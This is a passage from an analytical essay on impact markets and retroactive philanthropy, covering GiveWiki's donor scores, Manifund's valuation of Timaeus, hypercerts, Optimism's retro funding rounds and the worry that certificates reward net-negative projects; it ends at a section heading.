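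### From a writing contest to a ranking of donors

Dony Christie, Dawn Drescher and Matt Brooks began with certificates, opening a website for them in May 2022 and testing it with a contest. They announced that they and other interested funders wanted to spend about $10,000 on the impact of posts published on the EA Forum in May and June. They excluded investors for legal reasons, so the contest paid only for finished work, as the Impact Purchase had done.

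The judges had planned to use a tool that works out relative values from paired comparisons. As Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* explains, Drescher already had rough values and was working backwards from them to answer the tool's questions, so a spreadsheet worked just as well. The judges turned their averages into prices by asking what it would cost to hire someone to write an equally good post. They then offered to buy 20 per cent of each winning post, the share that roughly used up their budget.

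If they offered the full $10,000, they valued the winning posts at about $50,000 in total. The published list has nine posts, so the average offer would have been about $1,100. Most authors accepted, and one bargained for more. The posts covered subjects from newborn deaths to the nuclear arms race.

The organisers had expected about 40 per cent of the entries to be new posts, but only 3 of the 20 valid entries were. The organisers were fairly sure the contest had prompted those three. The other 17 authors had written their posts before they could have known about the money. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had described the contest as equivalent to a prize, which might at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they would perhaps have done anyway.

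Drescher concluded that impact markets need early investors, partly because a founder who sells shares cheaply before starting probably needs the money. Such a sale is weaker evidence of need than it sounds, because founders in the 2023 mini-grants sold shares in advance and one of the organisers still thought most of their projects would have happened without the market.

By April 2023 the team had dropped certificates. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, gave three reasons. Founders didn't want to issue certificates because they had to define their plans, agree on who had contributed and promise never to sell overlapping claims, with little prospect of payment. Legal advice on trading among accredited investors in the United States alone could have cost more than $100,000 and might not have helped. After several months of approaching funders, the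 team had found only two who were interested, one of them Alexander, and both soon lost most of their funding, which had depended on the Future Fund.

The team called its new site AI Safety Impact Markets and renamed it the AI Safety GiveWiki later in 2023. When a reader asked whether it was still a market, a team member suggested that "impact aggregator" might be a better name. The team hoped to bring back trading in stages, first with play money and eventually with credits that people could sell for dollars, as companies do with carbon credits.

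### How a donation becomes a score

In the talk *AI Safety Impact Markets* (2023), Drescher compared donors with inside knowledge of a field to business angels, who invest in startups too young for venture capital firms. Donors who could spend only a few hours a year choosing charities were supposed to use the site to follow these insiders.

The site gives each donor a fraction of the credit for a project. Earlier donations get a larger fraction, and in the standard version so do bigger ones. The order of donations matters, but not the time between them. Once the project is finished, evaluators score it. The site then multiplies each donor's fraction by the project's score and adds up the results for all the projects that donor has supported.

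Suppose Ines is the first to support a handbook on AI safety, with $1,000, and Tom follows with $4,000. Drescher's description doesn't include the exact weights, so this example assumes that the first donation counts in full and the second counts half. The weighted donations are then $1,000 and $2,000, so Ines gets a third of the credit and Tom gets two thirds. If the evaluators give the handbook a score of 300, Ines receives 100 and Tom receives 200.

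Tom gets a higher score than Ines although she found the project, and he may have donated only because she did. Drescher treated the size of a donation as a sign of confidence, but $4,000 from a rich donor can reflect less confidence than $1,000 from a student. The team was also trying out a score that ignored size, which would give Ines 200 and Tom 100 with the same weights for order.

A donation to a project that achieves nothing doesn't change the donor's score. Someone who supports 20 projects and has one success can therefore score as well as someone who supported only the successful one, despite wasting more money. GiveWiki also worried that one large, lucky donation could keep someone at the top for years, and was testing a version that counted only the past year's donations.

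The site then used the donor scores to recommend projects. A project gained support from each donation, and more if the donor ranked highly. A donor's influence depended on their rank rather than their score, which kept the richest donors from overwhelming everyone else. The site also ignored any donor who accounted for more than 90 per cent of a project's support, since that usually meant there was too little data.

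A donor with a high score mainly gains influence over other people's donations, whereas a certificate holder can hope to be paid. The only money a donor might receive was a prize, or a budget for making grants, from a funder who wanted to reward the top donors. Drescher hoped that people could one day donate for a living, but said in early 2023 that this was still some way off.

### How much money followed

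The value of a high score depended on how much money other donors would direct in response. The team therefore asked potential users of the site how much they gave each year and published the total.

| Stage in 2023 | Declared annual budgets | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | About $200,000 | A further $50,000 firmly committed by one donor |
| Talk | $391,000 from 38 donors | 46 projects on the site |
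| Renaming as GiveWiki | $614,401 from some 50 donors | Records of over 200 donors, 14 of them active in making recommendations |
| December | Over $700,000 from over 50 donors | Records of 220 donors and 88 projects |

These sums were everything the donors expected to give, and no donor had promised to follow the site's advice. When the total was $614,401, GiveWiki guessed that a person who registered their donations might move "probably < 10%" of that total, or at most about $61,000, to a better project.

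Drescher made a similar estimate in the discussion after the talk. If a tenth of the $391,000 arrived and about 50 projects shared it, the average project would get less than $800. The best might get over $10,000 and the weakest nothing. Founders seemed to agree that there was little to gain. Some would spend five minutes posting an existing proposal, and Drescher had to post proposals for others.

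Greg Colbourn made the clearest commitment, setting aside $50,000 for projects seeking a moratorium on AGI. But he had chosen the cause himself and, according to the appeal that announced his pledge, was already in touch with some of these projects. He seems to have used the site mainly to find projects to fund, which doesn't require donor scores.

GiveWiki asked donors to record when its ranking had led them to a project, so it could have counted how much money the ranking redirected. Its announcements give the declared budgets but not that total. There is no good evidence that the scores redirected a substantial sum.

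### What the evaluators concluded

In earlier evaluations, the team's three judges could settle questions in a call. For the third round, in late 2023, GiveWiki recruited ten outside evaluators, some of whom turned out not to have time. It asked them to score individual outputs, such as papers and recorded talks, and to assign credits to whole projects.

Eight weeks later, only two outputs had more than two evaluations. Two organisations scored far above the rest, but their scores came from one or two people. GiveWiki suspected the optimiser's curse, in which the highest of many unreliable estimates is likely to be too high. It set these scores aside and used the credits instead.

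Evaluators gave the most credits, 1,768, to FAR AI, a research organisation. AI Safety Events, which ran social gatherings at a machine learning conference, came second with 1,457, and the lowest-ranked of the 21 projects received 96. One evaluator had estimated that a single gathering was worth about 300 times as much as a recorded talk on AI takeover. But GiveWiki didn't include AI Safety Events in its top recommendations, because too few of the project's donors had registered their donations.

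The credits also didn't reflect what a project had cost. GiveWiki lacked the data, and Drescher argued that donors to an overpriced project were already penalized because they had less left to give elsewhere. That may justify leaving cost out of a donor's score, but someone deciding where to give the next $1,000 needs to know how much good it will do, and a project can earn many credits simply by spending a lot. One reader was "very confused" about what to conclude from the ranking. Drescher advised against focusing too much on the credits, which were meant to establish the donors' track records.

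The recommendations based on those track records were fairly conventional. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) named FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center as the top three. They were barely ahead of the rest. Support scores for 22 projects fell between 186 and 213, and Drescher thought the tenth project was probably hardly worse than the first.

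Only 36 of the 220 donors had supplied their own records. The team had taken most of the others from public databases, which mainly cover grants by large funders and donations to well-known organisations. The top three donors in the full ranking were Jaan Tallinn (a major funder of AI safety), Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. GiveWiki acknowledged that its three leading recommendations basically showed which projects were popular with grantmakers close to effective altruism. It had set out to find people who knew things the grantmakers didn't, but had too few of them to change the result.

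The third round is the last that the team is known to have completed. It is unclear whether the site is still in use.

### Guesses measured against guesses

Even with thousands of donors, a track record is only as good as the judgments behind it. In response to Drescher's talk, an AI safety researcher who had worked with MATS, a training programme for the field, objected that nobody can reliably tell which research brings us closer to controlling advanced AI, even after it is finished. Evaluators looking back have a little more information than the donors had, but not much more understanding. As a result, "we'll be measuring our guesses against our guesses", and a scoring system may appear to work only because those guesses agree.

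The researcher objected to judging technical research this way, because the most valuable work might be a breakthrough that nobody recognises for years. A donor who wants a high score has reason to avoid such work and support projects that reliably produce something evaluators like, the kind of project most funding already favours. The researcher had no such objection to judging campaigns for a pause in AI development. Such campaigns are messy, but people know roughly how politics works, so evaluators could learn from their mistakes.

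Drescher replied that GiveWiki's evaluations were about as good as those funders already relied on, and could cover many more small projects. He said most of the people it might help were living on savings or small grants, and would leave AI safety if they didn't get more money. They were unlikely to give up a brilliant but obscure idea for less than $1,000, but they might record a talk or add a feedback survey to make their work easier to judge. Someone who gained a reputation that way could later raise money for ideas no one else understood yet.

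The researcher answered that small changes can't always make important ideas easy to judge, and that the system should be compared with other ways of spending the same effort on funding, some of which might encourage better research. But the researcher expected the system to do more good than harm while it stayed small, and it did stay small. Drescher was even more pessimistic than the researcher about measuring impact in general, but more optimistic about how much easier it becomes with time.

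Judging projects afterwards settles whether a founder delivered, as it had in the 2023 mini-grants, but the comments from GiveWiki's third round show that evaluators still had to guess how valuable the finished work was. One evaluator thought a mathematical proposal for giving an AI safe goals was very unlikely to work but would be extremely valuable if it did. Another feared that a paper on generating computer code had done harm by making AI more capable. A high donor score was therefore decent evidence that someone could pick people who deliver, but much weaker evidence that they could pick research that makes AI safer.

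### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

In 2026, Manifund also proposed that donors follow people who had spotted good projects early. The proposal had no panel of evaluators and used later funding as the measure of success. Its main example was Timaeus, an AI safety group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training.

Timaeus began as a six-month project. According to Manifund (2026), Timaeus's first funding was $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 that autumn, and Manifund puts the total for the year at $599,700. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

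Manifund credited Timaeus with 20 per cent of that grant, or $32 million. Dividing $32 million by the $599,700 raised in 2023 gives a return of about 53 times the money. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting across all years.

The division makes sense only if donors had bought shares. They hadn't, so Manifund had to assume how many they would have received. *Impact markets made concrete* (2026) describes a model in which a charity starts with a million shares and sells 250,000 new ones each year to that year's donors. Timaeus's donors would have paid about $2.40 a share in 2023, so the regrantors would have received about 59,600 shares. In 2026, $32 million for another 250,000 shares works out to $128 a share, which makes the regrantors' shares worth $7.6 million.

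Other assumptions are just as defensible and give very different results:

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for the grant | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | 36 times | $5.15 million |
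| Timaeus sells a fifth of its shares every year | 27 times | $3.9 million |

Manifund considered 20 per cent a conservative share of the credit for Timaeus. About half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Manifund reduced Timaeus's share because Geoffrey Irving, from the institute, might deserve much of the credit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as supporting a new organisation led by Irving. Timaeus's share depends on how much less Coefficient Giving would have given if Timaeus had never existed, rather than on the number of founders it supplied, and nobody outside the negotiations is in a good position to estimate that. Timaeus has to deserve at least 14 per cent of the grant for the stake to be worth more than Manifund's $5.2 million.

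Resolution may not receive the whole $160 million either. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. With the base grant alone, the stake is just under $5.2 million.

Almost all of the return comes from this one grant. If the merger had not happened and Timaeus's latest funding had been the $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, the same method would have valued the regrantors' stake at about $830,000, still nearly six times what they paid.

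Manifund chose Timaeus because it already knew how Timaeus had turned out. In its appeal for the 2026 regranting programme, Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because most of the good in philanthropy comes from a small number of big successes. The comparison with $5.2 million does allow for failures in one respect, since if the $7.6 million is right, the programme made a profit even if every other regrant was worthless.

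But a single big win doesn't show that the regrantors chose well. Many funders made small bets on AI safety in 2023, so one of them probably backed whichever group later joined the largest grant. A fair test would value every regrant by the same rule, including those to projects that disappeared, and compare the total with what other funders achieved. Manifund's demonstration site doesn't do this yet. It covers only five organisations, which Manifund picked partly because they were well known.

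The calculation also treats a grant as if it were a company's profit. Someone who buys an early investor's shares in a startup expects the company to earn more than it spends. A charity spends its grants, and a large one may mean only that the work is expensive. Part of Resolution's funding depends on its need for computers, so buying more of them would raise Timaeus's notional value whether or not the research succeeded.

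Early donors also look better when funders have more money. Coefficient Giving reports that most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and that it often encourages groups to think about how they could spend more. A defender of Manifund's model agreed in a discussion that share prices would rise if more funding came in. Conversely, the value of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, has fallen on the demonstration site since Coefficient Giving reduced its support. Manifund suggested that an investor might see this as a good time to buy, which makes sense only if the price can differ from the value of the charity's work.

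The researcher's objection to GiveWiki also applies here. Coefficient Giving awarded the $160 million for research that Resolution had yet to do, so the grant was a forecast. GiveWiki's evaluators at least looked at finished papers and events. Manifund's method usefully identifies donors who anticipated a large funder's decisions, but not necessarily those who found the best research.

Timaeus reported a more modest benefit. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said Manifund's early support let the group start months sooner than it otherwise would have. If so, the regrantors paid for a few extra months of work, not for everything Timaeus became. Manifund argues that such months are valuable because AI is advancing so quickly. They may well have been worth $143,000, but the later grant isn't evidence that they were.

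Manifund also wanted to discourage funders from waiting for someone else to pay first. A reader proposed a simpler remedy. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the second grant should go back to the small funder. This would give small funders a reason to support projects they expect larger ones to like. Manifund replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund already had a similar arrangement for some of its grantmakers. Under the reader's rule, Timaeus's first backers would have got back only their $143,000, and no one would have had to decide how much of Resolution they had created.

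## Hypercerts and certificates recorded on a blockchain

Anyone who buys a share in the credit for a project needs to know which work it covers and whether the founder has already sold the same credit. Suppose a teacher sells a certificate for one course, then sells another for all her teaching that year. The second buyer pays for some credit that the first buyer already owns. The Impact Purchase had so few submissions that its organisers could check for such overlaps themselves, but a market with thousands of sellers would need another method.

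Hypercerts are an attempt to solve this problem with a standard format and a public ledger. In *Hypercerts* (2022), a researcher known as davidad proposed certificates that people could divide like company stock and that would help later funders reward earlier ones. Protocol Labs, a company that builds decentralised internet software, developed the idea, then passed the work to the independent Hypercerts Foundation, which it partly funds.

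The first hypercerts were tokens on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. People can add entries, but no single person can rewrite old ones. A token is an entry that assigns something to an address, which works like an account that only the holder of a secret key can use.

### How a hypercert defines a claim

In its white paper, the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) gave each hypercert six fields. Suppose that Nadia and Jonas run a weekend workshop on AI safety for students in Leeds and want to sell some of the credit. They might fill in the fields like this:

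| Field | What it states | Entry for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Who did the work | Nadia and Jonas |
| Scope of work | What they did | "Leeds AI safety workshop" and not "lecture videos" |
| Time of work | When they did it | January 10 to March 15, 2024 |
| Scope of impact | Which effects the claim covers | All |
| Time of impact | When those effects occur | From January 10, 2024, with no end date |
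| Rights | What owners are entitled to | Public display of their support |

A hypercert's scope of work consists of tags joined by "and" and "not". A hypercert tagged "planting trees" and "Germany" covers only tree planting in Germany. Nadia and Jonas exclude the lecture videos so they can sell the credit for those separately.

The two impact fields let a founder sell different effects of the same work to different buyers. In the foundation's example, someone who protects a forest creates one hypercert for the effect on carbon dioxide and another for all its other effects, including those on wildlife. But the rules don't allow a hypercert to exclude negative effects.

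None of the fields records how much good the work did. A hypercert can record that someone protected 200 trees in 2022, but a claim that this removed five tonnes of carbon dioxide belongs in a separate evaluation. Another evaluator may find that some of the trees were unhealthy and estimate four tonnes instead. For the workshop, one evaluator might confirm that 28 students came, and another might guess that two of them will go into research.

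When Nadia and Jonas publish their hypercert, they own all of it. If they sell 20 per cent to a supporter, Priya, she owns that share of everything in the table. Under the white paper's design, owners can also split a claim by its content. Nadia and Jonas could turn their 80 per cent into two hypercerts, one for preparing the workshop and one for the weekend. They would then own 80 per cent of each, and Priya would still own 20 per cent of the original.

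Owners can also merge hypercerts if they hold the same fraction of each. This is useful when several pieces of work are worth more together, such as five quarters of programming that produce one usable piece of software. Nobody can change a claim after publishing it, except by splitting or merging it. Owners can retire their shares by sending them to an address that nobody controls, which lets a philanthropist prove that they are the final buyer.

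### Finding two claims to the same work

The white paper's central rule is that no two hypercerts may cover the same effects of the same work. Two hypercerts conflict only if they overlap in every field that limits the claim. If Nadia and Jonas hold the workshop again in 2025, a hypercert for the second workshop doesn't conflict with the first because its dates are different. A hypercert for all their AI safety teaching in 2024 would conflict, because it would cover the first workshop again.

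The ledger doesn't stop people from claiming the same work more than once. Anyone can create a hypercert with any text, on any of several blockchains. The foundation gave the example of a hypercert on one blockchain for "IPFS", a file-sharing system, and another on a second blockchain that links to part of the IPFS code and lists the same contributor and dates. It planned search tools that would display similar claims side by side so that evaluators could report conflicts.

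Software can easily compare dates, but it is harder for it to work out that "Leeds AI safety workshop" is part of "our teaching". The Hypercerts Foundation's guide to creating a hypercert didn't make this easier. It advised founders to use a single tag for most projects, usually a short form of the project's name, which may reveal little about what the project did.

The format also allows a funder to pay twice for the same good in a way that no search tool would detect. Suppose a student from the workshop writes an important paper in 2027 and creates a hypercert for it. The two hypercerts don't conflict, because they list different contributors, work and dates. But the workshop's hypercert covers all its effects with no end date, including any part it had in causing the paper. A funder who pays the student for the paper's full value and then pays the workshop for inspiring it has paid for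 some of the same good twice. The Impact Purchase had this problem with people who had each helped save the same student group. Hypercerts make it clear who is claiming what, but buyers still have to decide how much credit each claim deserves.

### What a ledger cannot check

A blockchain can record that Priya's address holds 20 per cent of the workshop's certificate, when it received that share, and whether she has retired it. Other evidence is needed to establish that the workshop took place or did any good.

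Members of GreenPill Network tested whether hypercerts would help donors choose among its local chapters. *Lessons from GreenPill Network's Hypercerts Impact Funding Experiment*, by sejalrekhan, lanzdingz and bitbeckers, reports that chapters created hypercerts for six months of work and then asked for donations. The organisers expected chapters with more hypercerts to raise more money, but they couldn't test this properly because every chapter needed at least one to take part. Nobody reviewed the hypercerts, and some were "highly frivolous".

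The quality of a chapter's hypercerts seemed to have little effect on whether it received money. The organisers thought donors might not have understood the hypercerts, or might have been supporting their own chapter and one other. One reader looked through the hypercerts and couldn't see what they added to the project descriptions. Another pointed out that people can write anything they want in a hypercert.

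The Hypercerts Foundation expected independent evaluators to solve this problem, and argued that they would be more honest than the evaluators of ordinary grants. After a grant, both the founder and the funder want to hear that the project went well. A retroactive funder who hasn't yet paid wants the truth, so such funders should be willing to pay evaluators with a reputation for accuracy. The argument depends on buyers spending enough to make an evaluation worthwhile. GreenPill's 172 donors made 403 small contributions, and few people would commission an independent evaluation before giving a few dollars.

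### Donations, purchases and resale

The largest figures for hypercerts are counts of records, not sales. In *End User Experience & Adoption*, an application for retroactive funding from the cryptocurrency network Optimism, the Hypercerts Foundation reported that people had created almost 40,000 hypercerts from over 20,000 addresses, and that more than 30,000 addresses owned one.

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and community projects, let anyone who had donated at least $1 to a project claim a small share of the project's hypercert without buying it. Donors couldn't sell or transfer these shares, which were in effect receipts. Each project kept half of its hypercert and could transfer that half only once, to a supporter.

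The best documented sale of finished work followed Zuzalu, a temporary community with over 200 residents and 600 visitors that had cost more than $1 million to set up. Zuzalu invited participants to look through hypercerts for volunteers' work, choose those that had mattered to them, and pay for a percentage. In its application to Optimism, Zuzalu reported that people using more than 235 addresses paid 21.10 ether. At 2023 exchange rates, that was between $30,000 and $45,000, or less than 5 per cent of the event's cost.

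Zuzalu's buyers paid for completed work, but they were more like guests chipping in after a party than philanthropists looking for the most good per dollar. Because they had been there and knew what they had enjoyed, the work was easier to judge than most charity. It is hard to see how this would carry over to projects whose beneficiaries are poor, far away or not yet born. Zuzalu thanked early funders such as Vitalik Buterin for taking a risk but didn't offer to repay them. A later event, ZuConnect, collected another 17 ether and distributed it to contributors through hypercerts, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025).

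Two later rounds on Gitcoin raised donations for projects connected with hypercerts, with extra money from larger organisations to match what small donors gave.

| Round | Small donors | Their donations | Matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders of hypercert tools and pilots, 2024 | 592 | $9,130 | $59,975 |
| Nature projects, 2025 | 350 | $4,117 | $20,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Gitcoin's *Hypercerts Ecosystem Round* (2024), which mainly paid people to build on the format, so the round isn't evidence that anyone wanted to buy certificates. VoiceDeck, Devansh Mehta's journalism marketplace, raised $1,745 from small donors in the round, according to the *Retrospective of the Hypercerts Ecosystem Round during GG20*. That was about 14 times its reported certificate sales.

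The 2025 round came closer to paying for results, because the 29 projects had to report what they had achieved over the previous year and a half. GainForest, the environmental group that ran the round, says in its *Ecocerts Development Update* that the organisers used an AI system to evaluate the projects and help divide the money. But GainForest counted the payments as donations, and the average donor gave less than $12. In both rounds, more than four fifths of the money came from the organisations that supplied the matching funds.

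The foundation opened its own marketplace to the public in October 2024. By July 2025 it had announced sums for several funding rounds but no total for marketplace sales, so it is unclear how many people bought hypercerts there or who they were. The lack of a published total suggests that sales were not large.

The Hypercerts Foundation's *Sell a Hypercert* says that only a hypercert's creator can sell shares in it on the marketplace, for a 1 per cent fee, and that buyers can't sell or transfer their shares. This may have reduced the risk of breaking securities law, but it also meant that investors couldn't buy shares to resell at a profit. Priya could support Nadia and Jonas before their workshop, but she couldn't sell her 20 per cent to a philanthropist afterwards.

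A retroactive funder could still have sent money to whoever held the shares, without buying them. In March 2024 the foundation said it ultimately aimed to let funders reward early supporters this way, but no such payment appears in its later announcements. Davidad designed the format partly to repay early funders, but there is no documented case of one making a profit.

The use of hypercerts for AI safety seems to have stayed mostly hypothetical. The white paper gives preventing existential risks from AI as an example goal and suggests that AI safety projects could add their own fields to a hypercert. The projects the foundation has publicised since then are mainly about nature, open-source software, journalism and community events.

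### From tokens to shared records

In 2025 the Hypercerts Foundation moved hypercerts to the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. The foundation's *December 2025* (2025) describes this as a change of direction towards publishing evidence and evaluations that any application can use. A hypercert is now "not a token", according to the foundation's *What are Hypercerts?*, although the foundation still plans to let people attach tokens for funding.

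Each record's author chooses the server that stores it, and a cryptographic signature lets anyone check that nobody has tampered with the record. The Hypercerts Foundation's *How Hypercerts Work* lists four main fields: contributors, scope of work, time of work and rights. Nadia and Jonas could still describe their workshop in these fields, and over time they could add photographs, attendance figures and other people's evaluations to the record. But the main fields no longer include scope of impact and time of impact, which had let a founder sell one effect of a project separately from the rest.

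The new records are better suited to informing funders than to selling credit. A signature proves who published a claim, but it doesn't show who owns 20 per cent of that claim or prevent the author from publishing another claim to the same work. The token at least settled who owned each share. Without it, two buyers could each believe they had bought the whole workshop, unless the parties kept a separate list of owners.

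Recent uses fit this change of purpose. In a 2026 talk, the Hypercerts Foundation reported that Protocol Labs saves applications for research grants as hypercerts, so the format now also describes work that hasn't started. In an experiment, participants trained AI agents to represent them, and the agents divided $5,000 among proposals recorded as hypercerts. The foundation thought the agents' decisions were comparable to those the participants would have made themselves.

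The largest sum is for a funding round run by Ma Earth, which raises money for community projects that restore land. Restor (2026), a platform for such projects, announced that Ma Earth's third round would provide over $500,000 in matching funds for up to 100 projects. That is about 25 times the matching money in the 2025 nature round. Ma Earth records each project as a hypercert but funds the projects through donations and matching grants, which don't require anyone to buy a share of the credit.

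### Optimism's payments for past work

By contrast, Optimism, whose network runs on top of Ethereum, had a large budget for finished work and no investors. In autumn 2021 it paid $1 million to 58 projects that had already helped Optimism and Ethereum, an average of about $17,000 each. Twenty-two people, known as badge holders, voted on how to divide the money, according to the *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021). The round paid out about 32 times as much as the organisers of the 2023 forecasting mini-grants did.

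Optimism held at least three more rounds and kept changing how it counted votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, lists quadratic voting in the first round, averages in the second, and versions of the median in the third and fourth.

Under quadratic voting, the number of credits needed to vote for a project rises with the square of the number of votes. In a typical version, a voter with 100 credits can buy ten votes for one project or five votes for each of four. This discourages people from spending everything on a favourite, but it also rewards them for making deals. If Ana and Ben favour different projects and each spends all 100 credits on their own, each project gets ten votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each project instead, each person buys about seven votes per project, and each project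 gets about 14.

Averaging votes gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four badge holders think a project deserves $10,000 and a fifth thinks it deserves $20,000. If they all vote honestly, the average is $12,000. If the fifth votes for $60,000 instead, the average rises to the $20,000 they wanted. The median would be $10,000 either way, so the fifth voter would gain nothing by exaggerating.

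But medians don't necessarily add up to the budget. If three voters each want to give all the money to a different project, every project gets two votes for zero and one for the full amount, so all three medians are zero and nobody is paid. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) proposes a remedy called moving phantoms, which adds artificial votes to each project's list and raises them until the medians use up the budget. In this example, each project would get a third. The paper finds that this method has advantages in fairness and in resisting strategic votes.

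A better voting rule can stop people from gaining by misrepresenting their opinions, but it can't make those opinions accurate. The Hypercerts Foundation's own application shows how hard it was to judge impact. The foundation cited the 40,000 hypercerts that people had created as evidence of its impact, and 49 badge holders included it in their ballots. To value that work, a badge holder had to know how many of the hypercerts were receipts for $1 donations and whether the format had led anyone to fund a better project, neither of which can be determined from the total.

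Despite these problems, Optimism's rounds are evidence that retroactive funding can work on a larger scale without investors. All 58 projects in the first round had found other funding for their work, or had done it unpaid, before Optimism rewarded them. Gitcoin reports that other cryptocurrency networks, including Pocket Network and Solana, have also used versions of retroactive funding. Hypercerts gave founders a way to offer shares to early supporters, but came with no buyer whose budget was comparable to Optimism's, and the documented sales were small. The two cases suggest that committed buyers have been scarcer than ways of dividing and recording credit.

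Optimism's results don't show that investors are unnecessary. Its 58 projects could not include any that never started for lack of money, so the results don't measure how many more good projects investors might have made possible. Optimism also paid projects directly and didn't sell shares in them, so it never tested whether its budget would have attracted investors.

Optimism was also an unusual buyer because it paid for work that made its own network more useful, and made many of those payments in its own cryptocurrency. A philanthropist who pays for finished AI safety research gets no comparable benefit.

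The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* announced that even this buyer would not run its programme for at least 12 months, while the foundation reconsidered the programme's place in a strategy focused on business customers. Any developer who had worked unpaid through 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 had no round to enter. The foundation also planned to propose moving some or all of the tokens reserved for the programme to other uses. Later in 2026, the foundation's *Governance Update #12* indefinitely paused the Citizens' House, the body of badge holders who had judged the projects.

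## Screening out projects that might do harm

Optimism spent far more on finished work than the buyers in any certificate trial did. If a philanthropist promised that much to the holders of impact certificates, investors would have a good reason to buy them, but might also have a reason to fund projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author called Ofer made this objection in 2022 in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They thought Ryan Carey was probably the first to notice the problem. Cotton-Barratt had bought certificates in the Impact Purchase, and Carey had sold part of the credit for EA Melbourne in the same trial.

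### How a harmful project can attract investors

A retroactive funder may buy a project's certificates if the project does good. The certificates are worth nothing if the project achieves nothing or does enormous damage, because nobody can make the owners pay for the damage. An investor who cares only about profit therefore treats a disaster the same as a harmless failure.

Let V be the dollar value of a project's effects, with harm counted as negative, and suppose retroactive funders pay the full value of any good they see. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average return, will pay up to E[max(V, 0)], the average of V with harmful outcomes counted as zero. Society gains E[V], the average with harm included.

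Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. On average it does $100,000 of harm. But its certificates will be worth either $100,000 or nothing, so an investor may pay $50,000 for them. If the work costs $30,000, investors can fund it and expect a profit of $20,000. The price would be the same if the possible harm were $3 million.

Letting people bet against the project wouldn't help, because everyone in this example already has the odds right. The $50,000 is an accurate forecast of what buyers will pay on average, so anyone who sold the certificates short at $40,000 would expect to lose $10,000. The certificates would even sell for more than those of a safe project that is certain to do $20,000 of good, which would fetch only $20,000.

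Alexander gave a similar example on Astral Codex Ten. A $1 million project would cure malaria in Senegal, which is worth $5 million, but has a one in four chance of giving everyone cancer, at a cost of $100 million. By his estimate, the project does $20 million of harm on average, but an investor would still expect to get back $3.75 million.

### Why AI safety is a particular worry

For many charities, the worst likely result is wasted money. *Counterproductive altruism the other heavy tail* considers what follows if charitable projects can also, in rare cases, do very large amounts of harm. Donors could then no longer assume that a project will at worst have no effect, or that serious harm is too unlikely to matter.

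Cotton-Barratt and Ofer were most concerned about work on risks from technology and efforts to expand effective altruism. An AI safety experiment might make AI more capable, or a project might intensify the race between AI companies. A clumsy recruitment campaign might put people off for years. One participant in the discussion had tried to interest a billionaire in effective altruism in 2015, and suspected in 2022 that the attempt had made the billionaire harder to persuade.

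It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether such work did good. Ofer asked readers to imagine that everyone in effective altruism thought founding OpenAI was a mistake. If investors had seen a 10 per cent chance that some future philanthropist would pay $1 billion for its certificates, those certificates would have been worth $100 million from the start. One such philanthropist is enough, because the price depends on the highest bidder. Many buyers make investors less dependent on one judge's tastes, but also increase the chance that someone will pay for a harmful project.

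Ofer went further and argued that most projects with a real chance of preventing a catastrophe also have a real chance of causing one. Drescher found this view unusual. She could think of few ways a typical EA Forum post might do harm, and thought exceptions were rare. If Drescher is right, a market in written research needs only light supervision.

### The same incentive in grants, prizes and companies

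A philanthropist who expects a project to do $100,000 of harm has no reason to give it an ordinary grant, because the philanthropist would make no money if it succeeded. One overoptimistic grantmaker can still fund a project that all the others have sensibly refused, but that grantmaker has to believe the project is a good idea. In an impact market, investors could fund the project without anyone believing this, because they could profit if it succeeded.

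Prizes have the same asymmetry as certificates, since an entrant who does damage loses only the chance to win. The impactmarkets.io team (Drescher, Christie and Brooks) emphasized this in their published response to the objection, describing an impact market as a type of prize contest and pointing out that such contests don't routinely cause catastrophes. They also argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for something dangerous. However, investors in an impact market would fund gambles that people couldn't afford to take for a prize alone.

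Like investors in impact markets, company shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A commenter, Austin, thought it unfair to demand special safeguards from impact markets when startups don't have them, especially as laws on pollution and employment apply to both. Someone else replied that startups usually grow if their work is useful and stop if it isn't, and that people they harm can sue. But a project that publishes dangerous information may do lasting damage even if it closes the next day. Ofer added that certificates could pay for harmful work that no ordinary investor would fund because it has no customers.

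Ofer compared certificates with grants by imagining that philanthropists set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years. They could have given that money to projects they expected to do good. In the market, it would reward projects with a chance of impressive success, including some that every philanthropist would have refused to fund. A defender of the market has to show that investors would find enough good projects missed by grantmakers to make up for the harmful ones.

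### Paying only for good bets

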